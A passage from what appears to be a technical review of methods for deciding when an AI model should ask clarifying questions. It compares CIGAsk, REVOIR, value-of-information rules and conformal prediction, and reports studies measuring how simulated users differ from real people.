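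Ambiguity labels may not match what real users find ambiguous either. If an annotator marked "What's the weather in Paris?" as ambiguous because of Paris, Texas, CIGAsk's bonus would reward a question that nearly every user would find pointless. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* acknowledges that the bonus depends on the annotators' judgements, and that the policy may treat groups of users unevenly if they phrase requests differently. It advises developers to adjust the bonus for their own users.

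That adjustment is hard to get right. The policy asked on 68 per cent of ambiguous requests with a bonus of 0.1, 87 per cent with 0.3 and 79 per cent with 0.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the drop at 0.5 may be chance, but if it is, a developer still can't predict the effect of retraining. This matters because CIGAsk has no setting for the cost of asking, so it would need retraining if that cost changed, for example because a company moved its assistant from a chat window to phone calls.

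CIGAsk's training method worked on new tasks, but there is less evidence that a trained policy transfers without retraining. After retraining on conversations about short texts, F1 reached 0.724, compared with 0.638 for fine-tuning alone. On ambiguous trivia questions, retraining raised the share of exactly correct answers from 10.9 to 51.1 per cent. Each retraining required thousands of labelled examples. When the policy trained on financial questions was given ordinary trivia questions without retraining, it asked the user a question in 5.6 per cent of cases. One, about an Alcatraz prisoner, just repeated the user's query with "Do you mean" in front. Another sensibly asked for the year after a query about who won an Oscar "this month".

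Amortised policies have a similar limit. Their skills carry over to new cases of the same kind but hardly at all to a very different task. Dong and colleagues' explicit rule needed no training for a new task, but someone still had to set it up for each one.

### Users who won't answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on their ambiguous questions with an inattentive simulated user, who dismissed a clarifying question one time in five with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't include such replies.

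When the assistant's answer ended the conversation, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers with both the 8-billion-weight and the 70-billion-weight Llama model. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR with the smaller model scored within 0.004 of the version that maximises expected information gain (EIG), while asking about half as many questions. With the larger model, it had the highest correctness and the fewest questions and corrections combined. When the researchers raised the share of dismissals to as much as 90 per cent with the smaller model, the correctness of REVOIR and the EIG version held up, while the ReAct methods got visibly worse.

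Both robust methods use an explicit belief, which may explain their robustness. An answer like "I don't remember exactly" fits every hypothesis about equally well, so it should leave the belief almost unchanged. But the correctness score doesn't subtract anything for wasted questions. If only one question in ten gets a real answer, the question about the non-refundable ticket is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is less than a penalty of 1 for asking, so the assistant shouldn't ask it. If the rule treats an answer as certain, the question's value stays at 9 and the assistant keeps asking. A program could lower the estimated chance of an answer after each dismissal, but REVOIR's user model stayed the same in this test.

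A dismissal is also a mild problem, because the user doesn't say anything false. The test included no policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is evidence that explicit beliefs work better than prompting, but not that they work better than learned policies in general.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked their usual simulator's decisions to accept or reject answers against human judgments. Nine people from their university read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 conversations. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore accept some wrong answers, which weakens the case for acting first and waiting for corrections.

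### People who know the answer but don't give it

*From Questions to Decisions* reports 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator on 22 of the planning tasks in Ask2Decide. The planning agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each person had notes with the hidden facts, a check of every plan and an optional hint about which note a question concerned. They wrote 321 replies in their own words. The table compares them with a default simulator (a language model with one prompt) and a simulator calibrated on the human sessions.

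| | People | Default simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts given per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that withhold the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

After a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong, or hinted at the reason, even though they could see the missing fact. The rule that operators should answer only questions about specific objects may partly explain this, but the default simulator followed the same rule and withheld the fact far less often.

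The difference can reverse the choice between asking and acting. In the earlier example with corrections, acting first was worth 9.4 and asking first 9. This assumed that a correction tells the assistant everything it needs to know. Suppose instead that users withhold the correcting fact in a share w of corrections, and the assistant then never finds the right action. Acting first is now worth

9.4 − 0.3 × 10 × w = 9.4 − 3w

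Acting first is worth 9.19 with the default simulator's 7 per cent, so the assistant should act, but only 8.11 with the 43 per cent observed in people, so it should ask. The better choice switches from acting to asking at about 13 per cent. If the assistant can recover the fact by asking one more question, which subtracts 1 from the payoff, acting first is worth 9.27 even at 43 per cent. A good follow-up question after a rejection could prevent most of the loss.

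The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9 per cent of sessions with people and 48.5 per cent of sessions with the default simulator. People gave slightly more facts per reply, which may have helped before the first plan. After revisions the order reversed, and 7.6 per cent of final plans were impossible with people, compared with 6.1 per cent with the simulator. An assistant tuned on the default simulator could therefore learn to rely too much on corrections and too little on early questions.

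### Simulated users compared with real people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or an online shop. Normally a language model plays the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched people in its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success with it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers gave complete information early and quietly changed course when the agent made a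 mistake, whereas people were more likely to object.

An assistant that asks too few questions will look better than it should if the simulated customers volunteer everything at the start. Using a more capable model to simulate them doesn't reliably help. Training models to imitate people or play users didn't help much either, since the four such models in the comparison scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

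The simulators' ratings were also a problem. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall quality by 18 per cent of the scale. A policy rewarded for satisfying simulated users may therefore score well for asking questions that people would find tiresome. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this risk, but they didn't train a policy this way to test it.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated results by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels.

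The simulated runs underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans, while those that had succeeded in three of five runs succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time. Some of this comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since a task that happened to fail five times would probably succeed sometimes in further runs, even with the same simulator.

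The simulated results were also off by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. A developer who tunes an assistant on simulated users could therefore miss that it serves some people much worse than others.

In all these studies, people played a role with a written goal, so the results don't show how an assistant copes with users who haven't decided what they want.

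These differences affect both the explicit rule and the learned policy, because each depends on a model of the user. The explicit rule is easier to correct, though, once someone has measured the error. A developer who learns that people withhold 43 per cent of corrections can update that rate in the user model and run the rule again, whereas a learned policy needs a better simulator and more training.

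The calibrated simulator in *From Questions to Decisions* is a step towards such a simulator. Its replies were about twice as close to human replies as the default simulator's, and only 1.1 per cent of its answers in a factual check were wrong or invented. But its settings came from participants in the same study, so the match may be weaker with other people. The study used it to evaluate agents, not to train them.

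### Leaving room for an unlisted intent

An assistant can protect itself against a missing hypothesis by adding "none of these" to its list. In the midday example, suppose it reserves 10 per cent of its initial belief for an unlisted intent, and assumes that a user with such an intent is equally likely to answer yes or no. After the same two replies, it assigns about 89 per cent of its belief to the evening flight, 1 per cent to the morning flight and 10 per cent to "none of these".

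Suppose either ticket is worth −20 to a user who wants neither, and buying nothing is worth 0. Booking the evening flight is then worth about 6.6. A question that reveals whether the user wants the morning flight, the evening flight or neither would raise this to 9. The question is therefore worth about 2.4, so the assistant should ask it, whereas without the reserve it would have bought the wrong ticket.

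The size of the reserve is hard to choose. In this example it has to be above about 3 per cent to make the question worthwhile. If it is too large, the assistant will keep checking for unlisted intents that hardly any user has. Past conversations could provide an estimate, if someone records how often the user wanted something that wasn't on the list. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included a reserve, so their experiments don't show how well it works in a value-of-information rule.

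### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* corrects for overconfidence by using past cases where the right answer is known. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. For an assistant, it could work like this:

1. The developer collects 199 past requests and finds out what each user wanted.
2. For each request, a program calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true intent.
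3. The program sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the 190th. Suppose it is 0.985.
4. For a new request, the assistant keeps every intent with a probability of at least 1 − 0.985 = 0.015.
5. If only one intent remains, the assistant acts. If several remain, it asks.

If the new request comes from the same population as the old ones, the remaining set contains the true intent at least 95 per cent of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. If an overconfident model assigned 98 and 2 per cent to the two flights, the set would still contain both, and the assistant would ask.

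Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated and physical robots, so it has more experimental support than the "none of these" reserve in a value-of-information rule. Liang, Zhang and Fisac later combined the method with examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions in *Introspective Planning* (2024), and reported fewer needless questions with the same kind of guarantee.

The method can't keep an intent that the model never listed, unless the list includes an option for unlisted intents. The guarantee also fails if the assistant moves from flights to leases, because the old requests no longer resemble the new ones. Like a confidence threshold, the method doesn't account for the stakes, so a developer would have to choose a suitable level of coverage for each kind of action.

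### Checking a learned policy with an explicit rule

The two approaches could also be combined, with a learned policy handling the conversation and an explicit rule applying only before actions that are hard to undo. If the policy were about to buy a non-refundable ticket, a program would calculate the value of the best remaining question and ask it if that value exceeded the cost of asking. The program wouldn't run for exchangeable tickets, which would avoid most of the computation. A developer could also change the cost of asking before risky actions without retraining the policy.

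Using the rule to check the policy would help more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the policy fails to ask in 20 of 100 risky cases where it should, and the rule would catch 80 per cent of such cases. If their errors are independent, 4 mistakes remain. If both rely on the same language model and neither accounts for the possibility that the user means London, Ontario, the check will approve the policy's mistake. Using a different model for the check, or reserving some probability for unlisted intents, would make shared mistakes less likely.

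The published tests of REVOIR, CIGAsk and the rule of Dong and colleagues ran each method on its own, so they don't show how many mistakes such a check would catch. A test would need to record the cases where the policy would act but the rule would ask, and then find out from real users which choice was right.
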